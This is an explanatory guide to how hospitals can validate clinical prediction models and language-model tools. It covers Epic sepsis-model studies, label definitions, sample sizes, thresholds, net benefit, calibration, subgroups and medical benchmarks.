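| Deterioration Index | 7 | 542,983 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis Model, version 1 | 3 | 922,754 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned Readmission | 5 | 145,595 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 217,885 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
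| Patient No-Show | 2 | 93,863 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.77 |

Two other tools, each tested in one study, did well. The tool for predicting which emergency patients would need a bed had an AUROC of 0.84. The tool for predicting death in intensive care had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with the 0.90 Epic reported.

The gap is negligible for the Deterioration Index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death on the ward, and small for readmission. For sepsis it is large, and all 11 individual results fell below Epic's range. But those results come from only two organizations, with nine from the network of nine hospitals described earlier and two from the University of Michigan.

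The end-of-life gap of 0.13 comes partly from differences between the patients. Two of the three studies covered only people with cancer, who are harder to rank because they are more alike. One of those two also predicted death within six months rather than a year. The third study, of 215,731 people aged 65 or over, had an AUROC of 0.82, still well below Epic's 0.89.

Variation between sites matters more to a buyer than the averages. I², the share of the variation in results that chance does not explain, was at least 93% for all five tools. For sepsis, the 95% confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 covers only the average AUROC across hospitals. If the 11 results were a random sample of hospitals, the AUROC at a new hospital could be expected to fall between about 0.50 and 0.79. When Wong and colleagues later ran version 1 in the background at four health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.65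 to 0.84. The highest result was above even this wider range and matched Epic's claim.

The same threshold also performed very differently between groups. At an end-of-life score of 45, the index flagged 63% of the Stanford patients with metastatic cancer who died, with a specificity of 70%. Among the people aged 65 or over, it flagged 23% of those who died, with a specificity of 98%. Patel and colleagues could not compare calibration because most of the studies had not reported it.

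Epic replied that the studies had largely tested its first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Its spokesperson said that hospitals can tune the current sepsis model to their own patients, that researchers had independently validated it at four health systems, and that Epic already advises customers to validate and customize its models locally. Epic is right about the versions, and a buyer should always check that the evidence concerns the version on offer. But by Epic's own count, more than 100 organizations were still using the first sepsis model in August 2025. Epic also did not explain in its reply why its figures for version 1 were so much higher than other people's.

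### How the label can create a gap

Epic's definition of a sepsis case partly explains the gap between the sepsis model's claimed and measured accuracy. Malcom reports Karandeep Singh's account in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Singh, a researcher on the first Michigan study, said that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic also set the onset at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it.

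Suppose 100 patients have sepsis by clinical criteria, and clinicians recognize and bill for 70 of them. A model flags 60 of those 70 but only five of the 30 that clinicians missed. Its sensitivity is 86% (60 out of 70) when measured against billing codes, but 65% (65 out of 100) when measured against clinical criteria. Using billing codes also means counting the five most valuable alerts, those for patients clinicians missed, as false alarms.

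Timing can similarly make a model look better than it is. Version 1 used antibiotics as one of its inputs. If a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics, the score may jump at 10:15. A test that counts the later score will credit the model with a case the doctor had already found.

The Michigan researchers used a definition close to that of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave the model no credit for alerts that came after a clinician had acted. On nearly 40,000 hospitalizations, the AUROC was 0.63. The model raised an alert for almost one in five patients, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Singh thought the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that Epic's definition was not the one that matters to patients. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. The study used a different hospital as well as a different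 definition, so it can't show how much of the gap each one caused.

### Models that other hospitals tested

Some models keep their accuracy at other hospitals. Duke Health built Sepsis Watch for its own hospitals. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation of a sepsis machine* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 for the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system.

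The AUROCs of 0.9 for Sepsis Watch and 0.65 for Epic's model aren't directly comparable. The Sepsis Watch results come from emergency departments, which see many people with minor problems whom a model can easily rank below septic patients, while most of the Epic results come from people admitted to hospital. Duke researchers also took part in the Sepsis Watch test. Even with such a high AUROC, most alerts could be false. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average PPV as the threshold moves from strict to lax, was only 0.177 to 0.252.

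A model can also perform worse than its maker reported and still be useful. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) tested a commercial model at two children's emergency departments, counting alerts at the threshold and time at which nurses saw them. The model was less accurate than the maker had reported. After the alerts began, children with sepsis received their first rapid infusion of fluid 16.7 minutes sooner on average. The average time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result. Deaths fell from 6% to 4%, which could have been due to chance. The study compared one period with a later one, so other changes in care may explain some of the improvement.

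### Whether tests elsewhere are worth having

Researchers disagree about how much effort should go into external validation. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue that it has become the deciding test for medical models and is unsuited to that role. Researchers usually choose outside datasets because they are available, not because they resemble the hospitals that will use the model. An outside dataset also can't show whether a model is useful, since that depends on what local staff do with its output. Youssef and colleagues think a model whose inputs reflect how a hospital runs should not be expected to work everywhere. They would want to know how a readmission model could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

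They propose that every hospital test a model on its own past records, run it silently, fine-tune it on the data collected and repeat the test periodically. They see Epic's decision to tune its sepsis model to each hospital as a step in this direction.

Van Calster and colleagues accept most of these premises. They hold that no model is ever finally validated, and they also recommend local tests. But they want more external validation, at many sites, because it reveals how much a model's performance varies. They object to treating one outside test as a pass. Some journals require such a test for new models, which may tempt researchers to report only a favorable one.

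Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 models for cardiovascular disease, in which the median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in outside data. About a third of the fall occurred because the outside patients were more similar to one another than the original patients were. A hospital that saw only its own result could not easily tell whether the model or the mix of patients was responsible.

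For a hospital choosing a product, Van Calster and colleagues make the stronger argument, because local data is often scarce. Their rule of thumb is that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 patients in the smaller group, usually those with the condition. At the children's emergency departments, where 0.34% of visits involved sepsis, that would require roughly 29,000 to 59,000 visits. A small hospital might need years to collect them, and few hospitals could test every competing product on their own records.

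Good results from several hospitals make a local test worth paying for if they are for the version on sale, use a label the buyer accepts and come from people independent of the maker. Even then, they are not grounds for skipping the local test, copying another hospital's threshold or relying on its PPV. Poor results at several similar hospitals can be reason enough to drop a product without testing it locally, unless the maker has since changed the model.

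## Testing the model on the hospital's own past patients

A retrospective local test runs the model on past patients whose outcomes the hospital already knows. The test does not affect anyone's care, and the hospital can try many thresholds on the same data. Making the test resemble real use is hard, because it is easy to include patients or information that the model would not be given on a ward.

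### Setting up the test

The hospital should include every eligible patient from a recent period, from every scanner and ward where the model will run. If staff choose the cases, they may choose the clear ones. The months covered also matter. Wong and colleagues had data from November to March at the University of Michigan but only from August and September at Emory, so neither sample covers a whole year.

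Hospital databases contain records that don't belong to real patients, including "test patients" that staff create to try out new software and "ghost" admissions left over from a change of records system. In *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, Albu, Gao and colleagues (2025) advise filtering out test patients during data extraction because they are hard to detect later.

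A large group of patients whose outcomes are easy to predict can make a model's overall score misleading. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a health system with nine acute hospitals, tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 198,494 hospital visits and stays. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who had 4,328 of the 5,832 cases of sepsis. About two-thirds of the visits and stays were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home. A hospital that mainly wants alerts for admitted patients needs to see the results for those patients separately.

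The label needs a written definition, a time of onset and an agreed way of assigning it. For an image reader, it might be a biopsy result or the opinion of radiologists who have not seen the model's output. For a risk score, it is often a database query. The Mass General Brigham researchers compared three standard definitions of sepsis using the same scores:

| Definition | Main use | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
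|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's hospital quality reports | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

Even naming the sepsis definition isn't specific enough, because two studies can apply the same one differently. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the same Epic model at the three hospitals of Tufts Medicine, near Boston. It used Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues did, but with a shorter organ-failure scale.

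Someone should check a sample of the query's labels by hand. The Mass General Brigham researchers reviewed 35 random records. That is enough to expose a badly wrong query, but even if the reviewer finds no errors, the true error rate could be as high as 8%. Reviewing the query's positive cases also won't reveal the cases it misses. Sepsis-3 queries search for cultures and antibiotics, so they leave out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, and the test can't show whether the model would have detected it.

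The model must not receive any data that staff recorded after the moment of the decision. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital from only the diagnosis codes for the same stay, and the AUROC was about 0.97. The most informative codes included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Hospitals finalize these codes only after discharge, so no doctor could have used the predictions. Of 92 published models that predicted an event during the same stay, 37 used such codes. All 92 drew on one family of public datasets, so the rate elsewhere may differ.

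Ramadan and colleagues recommend fixing the time of prediction in advance and using only data that the record system had stored by then. Other timestamps can be misleading. If a nurse draws blood at 8:00 and the result reaches the record at 9:30, a test that uses the draw time gives the model the result 90 minutes before it would be available in practice. Even a "present on admission" mark doesn't show that a code was in the record at admission, because coders add the mark afterwards.

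Next, the hospital records the model's version, its settings and whether the maker has tuned it to local data, and changes none of these until the test is over. Patients whose records were used for tuning can't also be in the test. Mass General Brigham tuned its copy on encounters from January to May 2023 and tested it on encounters from March to August 2024.

The last step before running the model is to write down what counts as a pass. Otherwise, the hospital may settle for whatever the model achieves. For a sepsis alert, the hospital might require that at least one alert in five be correct, that a nurse can respond to all the alerts, and that the model not perform much worse for any large patient group than for the rest. It should also decide whether only the estimate must meet each requirement or its whole margin of error must. Van Calster and colleagues consider four results essential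 to report: the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical usefulness such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks of patients with and without the condition.

### How many patients the test needs

A test with too few ill patients says little about sensitivity, however many healthy patients it includes. To measure a proportion to within a margin of d, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs

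n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

patients, where p is the expected value of the proportion. For sensitivity, n counts only patients with the condition. If the hospital expects a sensitivity of 80% and wants to measure it to within 5 percentage points, it needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² = 246 ill patients. If 2% of patients have the condition, that means about 12,300 patients in all. A margin of 10 points takes 62 ill patients, or about 3,100 in all.

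Other measures need fewer patients. *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) also gives formulas for specificity and PPV. Suppose 2% of patients are ill and the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which makes its PPV 14%. Measuring the PPV to within 5 points takes about 1,600 patients. Measuring the specificity to within 5 points takes only about 140, but that margin is too wide to be useful here, because the estimated number of false alerts could be off by 49 per 1,000 patients in either direction. Narrowing the margin to 1 point takes about 3,500 patients.

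The formula is unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0% or 100%. If a model flags all 20 ill patients in a sample, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. Whittle and colleagues suggest adding two successes and two failures to the data before calculating the interval. The lower end of the interval for sensitivity is then about 80%.

Calibration usually needs the most data. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) describe the rule of thumb of 100 to 200 patients in the smaller group as only a starting point. In their example, a model predicts which patients admitted with COVID-19 will deteriorate, and 43% of patients do. Measuring the AUROC to within 0.05 required 347 patients, while measuring the calibration slope to within 0.15 required 949, of whom 408 would deteriorate.

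Riley and colleagues simulated testing a perfectly calibrated model with less data, drawing 100 random samples of 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the apparent risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the samples. A hospital with a sample that small could easily reject a well-calibrated model or accept a poor one. The free program *pmvalsampsize* calculates how many patients are needed, and it can also estimate how precise the results from a hospital's existing dataset will be.

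A small hospital may have to accept a wide margin of error. At Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals, which are small rural hospitals, five and a half months of records contained 102 cases of sepsis by the Sepsis-3 definition and only 19 by Medicare's. A sensitivity of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points with 102 cases and about 18 points with 19. A small hospital could add older records, but these may come from different scanners or practices. It could also pool its data with similar hospitals, provided it checks that their results agree. If neither works, it can still rule out a very bad model and then extend the silent run.

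Sensitivity is harder to estimate for subgroups because they include fewer ill patients. If a group makes up a tenth of patients and has the same 2% rate of disease, a test of 12,300 patients will include only about 25 ill members of that group. The margin of error for the model's sensitivity in that group is then about 16 points. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 31,000 patients in all.

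### One sepsis model in four health systems

Wong and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic model, tuned locally at each of four health systems, on 227,091 encounters, far more than most hospitals will have. The data came from live use, so the alerts may have influenced how clinicians behaved, but a hospital testing the model on past patients would make the same calculations. The alert counts below are for each system's 60%-sensitivity threshold and were calculated from the study's figures for sepsis rate, sensitivity and specificity.

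| Per 1,000 encounters | Michigan | Oregon Health & Science | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| True alerts | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| False alerts | 163 | 112 | 58 | 39 |
| PPV | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

If the pass mark were a PPV of 0.20, or one correct alert in five, the model would pass at Oregon and Emory and fail at Michigan. MetroHealth, a safety-net system in Cleveland, is borderline because the 95% confidence interval for its PPV runs from 0.19 to 0.21. The model's AUROC is highest of the four at MetroHealth, but its PPV is lower there than at Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common.

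No single threshold suits all four systems. Every patient whose score peaked between 14 and 34 would trigger an alert at Michigan's threshold but not at MetroHealth's. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommended starting the evaluation with a threshold of 25. At Tufts, which used the untuned version, this caught 62% of cases. At Michigan, it would have caught fewer than 60%. At the other three systems, it would have caught more than 60% but produced more false alerts than the table shows.

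Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory, 71.5% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 38.9% at Michigan. The two systems with the lowest AUROCs were the only two made up entirely of specialist referral centers, whose patients tend to have more complicated illnesses.

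A higher AUROC did not mean an earlier warning. Wong and colleagues treated the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the moment clinicians suspected sepsis. When the model caught a case, its score typically crossed the threshold 7.1 hours before that moment at Michigan but only 1.4 hours before at Emory. A hospital that wants time to act should measure this lead time as well as accuracy.

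The 60% sensitivity also leaves out patients whom the analysis dropped because they became septic in their first hour without a blood count. These were 30.1% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, 20.0% at MetroHealth, 15.4% at Oregon and 9.8% at Emory. Michigan therefore had about 59 cases per 1,000 encounters, not 41, and the model caught 25 of them. Counting the dropped cases as misses lowers sensitivity to 42% at Michigan, 48% at MetroHealth, 51% at Oregon and 54% at Emory. Some of those patients may have been so obviously ill on arrival that an alert would have added nothing. But a hospital should calculate both figures, because the 60% overstates the share of all its sepsis cases that the model would catch.

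### Marking each patient or marking each score

The figures in the table count one result per encounter. An encounter counts as a true alert if the score crosses the threshold at any point before sepsis begins, even days before. The alternative is to evaluate every score, which the Epic model produces every 15 minutes. A high score then counts as correct only if sepsis begins within a set time, called the horizon.

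Suppose a model scores patients every 15 minutes, and one patient's score crosses the threshold ten hours before sepsis begins and stays above it. Evaluating the model per patient counts this as one success. Evaluating it per score, with a four-hour horizon, counts 16 correct predictions and 24 false ones, because the first six hours of high scores came more than four hours before sepsis. If another patient stays above the threshold for a day but never develops sepsis, the per-patient method counts one false alert and the per-score method counts 96.

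Wong and colleagues used both methods, with the same thresholds.

| What they marked | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each encounter, once | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.13 to 0.26 |
| Each score: sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 to 0.86 | 0.25 to 0.44 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Each score: sepsis within 12 hours | 0.75 to 0.85 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.03 to 0.05 |
| Each score: sepsis later in the stay | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.19 to 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.26 |

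With a four-hour horizon, there were 24 to 69 high scores for each correct one. A nurse would see fewer alerts than that, since hospitals usually silence repeats. The right testing method depends on how staff will respond to an alert. If an alert puts the patient on a watchlist for the rest of the stay, evaluating the model by encounter is reasonable. If it sends a nurse to the bedside at once, the hospital needs to know how often sepsis begins soon after an alert.

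Tuttle and colleagues found an even larger gap at Tufts. Evaluating the model once per hospitalization gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for each true one. Evaluating its predictions throughout the stay, with an eight-hour horizon, gave an AUROC of 0.62 and 24 false alerts for each true one. They argue that the first method is biased in the model's favor. For patients with sepsis, they had counted only the highest score in the eight hours before onset, which left out earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis typically stayed only 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm.

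The AUROC of 0.62 is also much lower than the 0.84 that Mass General Brigham found with the same horizon. Mass General Brigham's model was tuned, but the way the AUROC was calculated may also explain some of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues calculated it separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results. Pooling all the scores can raise the AUROC because high scores and sepsis are both most common soon after arrival, much as pooling two hospitals raised the pneumonia detector's AUROC. Comparing patients at the same point in their stay removes this effect.

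If a hospital plans to silence repeat alerts, its test should silence them too. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing because they found that blocking repeat alerts for eight hours after one fired greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the rest were still false. At Tufts, the same rule lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think early false alerts silenced later ones that would have come just before sepsis began. If so, it might be better to allow a new alert if the score rises sharply during those eight hours, which the hospital can test on the same records.

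Alerts that come too late should not count. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested version 1 of the model in two emergency departments in Houston. The model raised an alert for 41.5% of patients with sepsis at some point during their stay, but half of those alerts came after sepsis had begun.

### Choosing a threshold

Van Calster and colleagues reject the common shortcut of picking the threshold that maximizes sensitivity plus specificity, because it treats a point of each as equally valuable. When a disease is rare, this means accepting many false alerts for one more true one, up to 33 at Mass General Brigham, where 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. The threshold that best balanced the two measures there was 9, and it flagged 21.2% of all encounters. For patients admitted through the emergency department, it was 18,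 which still flagged 35.7% of them.

Fixing the sensitivity in advance has a similar weakness. Van Calster and colleagues point out that requiring a model to find 90% of cancers can mean very different thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence. The 60% sensitivity in the sepsis study was useful for comparing health systems, but it isn't a target for every hospital.

Staff time limits how many flagged patients a hospital can check. Michigan and MetroHealth each had about 270 encounters a day during the study. At the 60% thresholds, Michigan would have flagged about 51 patients a day, seven of them with sepsis, and MetroHealth about 13, three of them with sepsis. If Michigan's nurses could check only 25 patients a day, the hospital would have to raise its threshold and miss more cases, or find more nurses. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of alerts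 for palliative care, sets the threshold based on the share of patients the hospital wants to flag. It also accounts for patients who would get the right care without an alert, so that it doesn't count what clinicians already do as a benefit of the model.

Capacity shows how many alerts a hospital can handle, but not whether they are worth having. Net benefit addresses that by putting true and false alerts on one scale. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, define it as

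net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × t/(1 − t).

Here t is the lowest risk at which clinicians would want to act. The first term is the share of all patients who get a true alert. The second is the share who get a false alert, weighted by how much a false alert matters compared with a true one. Vickers and colleagues compare the difference between the two terms to an importer's profit, with t setting the exchange rate between false and true alerts. If clinicians would check up to ten patients to find one with sepsis, t is 10% and nine false alerts cancel one true alert.

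At that rate, Michigan's 25 true and 163 false alerts per 1,000 encounters have a net benefit of 25 − 163/9, which is equivalent to about 7 true alerts with no false ones. MetroHealth's 11 true and 39 false alerts also come to about 7. Michigan has the lower PPV but more sepsis to find, so the alerts are worth about the same in both places. If clinicians would check only five patients to find one with sepsis, each false alert cancels a quarter of a true one. MetroHealth's net benefit is then close to zero, and Michigan would be better off with no alerts. Alerts are better than none only if the PPV is higher than t.

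A PPV above t doesn't mean the threshold is the best one, because PPV is an average over all alerts, and the alerts added by lowering the threshold can have a PPV below t. At Mass General Brigham, a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases had a PPV of 0.20, or about 18 true and 70 false alerts per 1,000 encounters. Lowering the threshold to 9 caught 82.4%, with about 24 true and 187 false alerts. The stricter threshold is better for a hospital willing to accept nine false alerts for each true one (t = 0.10). The lower threshold averages about eight false alerts for each true one, but the extra six or seven true alerts come with about 117 false ones, or roughly 18 each. Net benefit is therefore about 10 per 1,000 encounters at the stricter threshold and 3 at the lower one.

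Clinicians rarely agree on one value of t, so a decision curve plots the model's net benefit over a range of values, alongside the net benefit of treating everybody and of treating nobody. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if it has the highest net benefit across the whole range that clinicians consider reasonable. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model was beneficial only at low values of t, where false alerts are given little weight. Its PPV stayed at or below 50% at every threshold.

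The same plot should include the tool the hospital already uses. At 60% sensitivity, version 1 of the Epic model had a PPV between 0.07 and 0.14 in the four health systems, so even Michigan gained by switching to version 2. Vickers and colleagues argue that a hospital choosing between two acceptable options should take the one with the higher expected net benefit, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. That makes sense when switching is easy, but a small, uncertain gain may not justify the work of replacing a familiar tool.

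### Reading a calibration plot

If clinicians will see the predicted risk itself, or if the threshold is meant to be a probability, the hospital also needs to check calibration. The simplest check is the ratio of actual to predicted cases, which is below 1 if the model overestimates risk on average. If 2% of patients are ill, measuring this ratio to within about 20% requires roughly 5,700 patients.

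A ratio of 1 can occur even when the model overestimates risk for some patients and underestimates it for others. A calibration plot shows these errors. The hospital sorts patients by predicted risk and divides them into groups, often ten of equal size. It plots each group's average predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the share who had the condition on the vertical axis. Points on the diagonal mean the average predictions are correct, points below it mean they are too high, and points above it mean they are too low. If the points are above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, the predictions are too extreme, which corresponds to a calibration slope below 1.

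For a rare condition, most of the groups fall in the bottom left corner, where errors are hard to see. Enlarging the area around the threshold helps, since an error there changes what happens to patients. Whether the model predicts 70% or 90% matters little if doctors treat everyone above 10%. Riley and colleagues advise that the curve should at least be precise near the thresholds that clinicians might use.

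Hospitals should compare summary calibration figures with the disease rate. At Mass General Brigham, the average gap between predicted and actual risk for Sepsis-3 was 5 percentage points, while only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. An Epic score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, although the score looks like a percentage. A hospital can use such a score to trigger alerts if it has measured the positive predictive value at its chosen threshold, but it should recalibrate the score before showing it to clinicians as a risk.

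### Checking subgroups

The hospital should choose the subgroups before the test, because on average one in 20 comparisons will look statistically significant by chance. The usual subgroups are based on age, sex, race and ethnicity, along with the scanners and wards in the hospital's inventory. The hospital should compare sensitivity and specificity at the chosen threshold across subgroups, as well as the AUROC. The Tufts results at a threshold of 25 show why the AUROC alone is not enough.

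| Group at Tufts | Cases of sepsis | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 54 | 0.87 | 35.2% | 99.2% | 22.9% |
| 34 to 69 | 445 | 0.86 | 58.9% | 91.1% | 15.6% |
| Over 69 | 550 | 0.75 | 67.1% | 67.8% | 13.7% |

The AUROC is almost the same for the two younger groups, but the model missed about two-thirds of the sepsis cases among people under 34. Among people over 69, it flagged nearly a third of those without sepsis. Alerts for the youngest group were the most likely to be correct, which suggests that a lower threshold for them would find more cases with an acceptable number of false alerts. The youngest group had only 54 cases, so the model's sensitivity for them could be anywhere from about 22% to 48%, but even 48% is well below the figure for older patients.

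Tuttle and colleagues describe the model's performance as similar across racial groups. Its sensitivity was 63.1% for White patients and 59.7% for Black patients. But only 77 Black patients had sepsis, so the true difference could be anything from 15 points in favor of White patients to 8 points in favor of Black patients, and a serious gap can't be ruled out. Specificity did differ, at 84.7% for White patients and 94.0% for Black patients. Differences in age could explain some of this, which a hospital could check by comparing patients of similar age.

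Wong and colleagues studied many more patients and found that the model's performance in each group closely tracked how common sepsis was there, with no other major differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity. This is reassuring about the model in general, but it may still rank patients least accurately in the groups with the most sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.95 for emergency patients triage nurses had classed as less urgent and 0.74 for those who needed immediate care.

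When a group is too small to test, the hospital should report the number of cases and the margin of error, rather than leave the group out or claim that the model works equally well for it. At Mass General Brigham, for example, the group recorded as multiracial or other had 36 cases of sepsis among 2,268 encounters. The hospital can keep collecting cases during the silent run and after the model goes live. It can also decide in advance how large a gap would make it change the threshold or stop using the model for that group.

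## Testing tools that read and write clinical text

A hospital can test a risk score by comparing it with a label for each patient. Visit notes written by a language-model tool are harder to check this way, because two good notes of the same visit may not share a sentence. The hospital also can't assume that the tool would write the same note twice, or that the underlying model will be the same next month.

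### No answer key and no fixed output

A clinician's note from the same visit is an unreliable standard for judging a tool's output because clinicians' notes contain errors too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. A hospital therefore has to check the output against what the tool received. For a tool that writes notes, this is the recording of the visit, and for a tool that summarizes records, it is the original record.

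Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different text. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4, three times each. On average, two answers to the same question shared only 62% to 66% of the clinical concepts, such as diagnoses and tests, that either answer added. Comparing only totals can miss such differences. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted the same 1,131 research records twice under the same settings. It kept 493 records in one run and 509 in the other, but its decision changed for 94 records.

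The maker can also replace the model without the hospital doing anything. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) could not include Gemini 3.5 Flash in its final tests because Google had retired the model and redirected requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A result from the old model may not apply to the new one. Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.3's answers were easier to read in ChatGPT than through the programming interface that researchers use, while GPT-5.4's were harder to read in ChatGPT. The clinical content differed less. A hospital should test the product its staff will use, with the same note templates and connection to patient records.

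### What the medical benchmarks measure

The simplest medical benchmarks consist of exam questions, which a program marks against an answer key. MedQA uses multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 14 models on it in September 2026. Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna did best, with 94.7%, compared with 87% for human experts. On MedMCQA, which uses Indian medical entrance exams, the same two models scored 83.8% and experts scored 90%. OpenEvidence's Darwin model scored 100% on MedQA, according to *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark* (Bruce, 2026).

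MedQA therefore no longer distinguishes between the best models. It is still useful to a hospital that wants to run a small model on its own computers, because the small models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's test scored from 67.5% to 94.0%.

OpenAI's HealthBench tests written answers in 5,000 realistic health conversations, which OpenAI created with 262 doctors from 60 countries. It has about 48,000 medical criteria for a good answer. Another model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria each answer meets, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 scored 67.2% overall and 46.2% on a harder subset.

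A 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, tests clinical tasks. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside the ChatGPT for Clinicians product and 48.1 outside it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. Doctors with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The highest score on LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* page is 66.0, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. About a third of the examples came from doctors trying to expose weaknesses, and OpenAI overrepresented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5, so these scores don't mean that a third or more of ordinary answers are wrong.

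Stanford's MedHELM (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks from clinical practice and has several models grade the answers to avoid the biases of any one. Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Medmarks* that most of MedHELM's datasets are not public, so other groups can't repeat the tests. They offer an open alternative with 30 benchmarks, including some on correcting and writing clinical notes. They tested 61 models, and GPT-5.2 ranked first on the open-ended tasks. The average score on the hardest exam questions was only about 24%. In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) describe MedEvalArena, a benchmark that researchers can regenerate with new questions if models may have seen the old ones in training.

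A benchmark score also depends on the model's settings. In its *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI says it measures capabilities at maximum reasoning effort and safety at the lowest settings it deploys. A hospital that runs the model at low effort to save time or money may not get the advertised capabilities.

### Changing the question without changing the medicine

A clinician who knows the answer to a question should still know it when the wording or layout changes. Researchers have used this idea to measure how much of a model's score depends on the form of the question.

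Removing the answer options caused the largest drops in accuracy. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested 12 models on 2,576 exam questions, and average accuracy fell from 82.3% with options to 50.9% without them. GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model without options, fell from about 90% to about 66%. Some of the drop may come from the questions themselves, because a question written to have a single best option can have several reasonable answers when the list is removed. But clinicians using the tool won't give it a list of options.

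Memorized questions explain only a little of the original score. Nananukul and Kejriwal also gave each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The top models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions, and models were on average 7.4 percentage points more accurate on the questions they could reconstruct. Most of their correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct.

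In another experiment, described in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 68 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers" and kept the other options. Accuracy fell by between 9 and 38 percentage points across six models, and the two trained to reason step by step lost the least. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (2026) reports the same problem in newer models. A similar replacement lowered accuracy in 21 of 23 model configurations, and the most accurate model overall fell from 82.5% to 67.0%.

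The order of the facts can also affect the outcome. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the findings from 1,050 case reports one at a time. After each finding, the model could wait or commit to a diagnosis. Rearranging the early findings changed the outcome in 29% to 53% of comparisons, depending on the model, partly because a different order can prompt a model to commit too early. A tool that reads a whole record at once can't commit too early in this way, so these rates may not apply to a summarizer.

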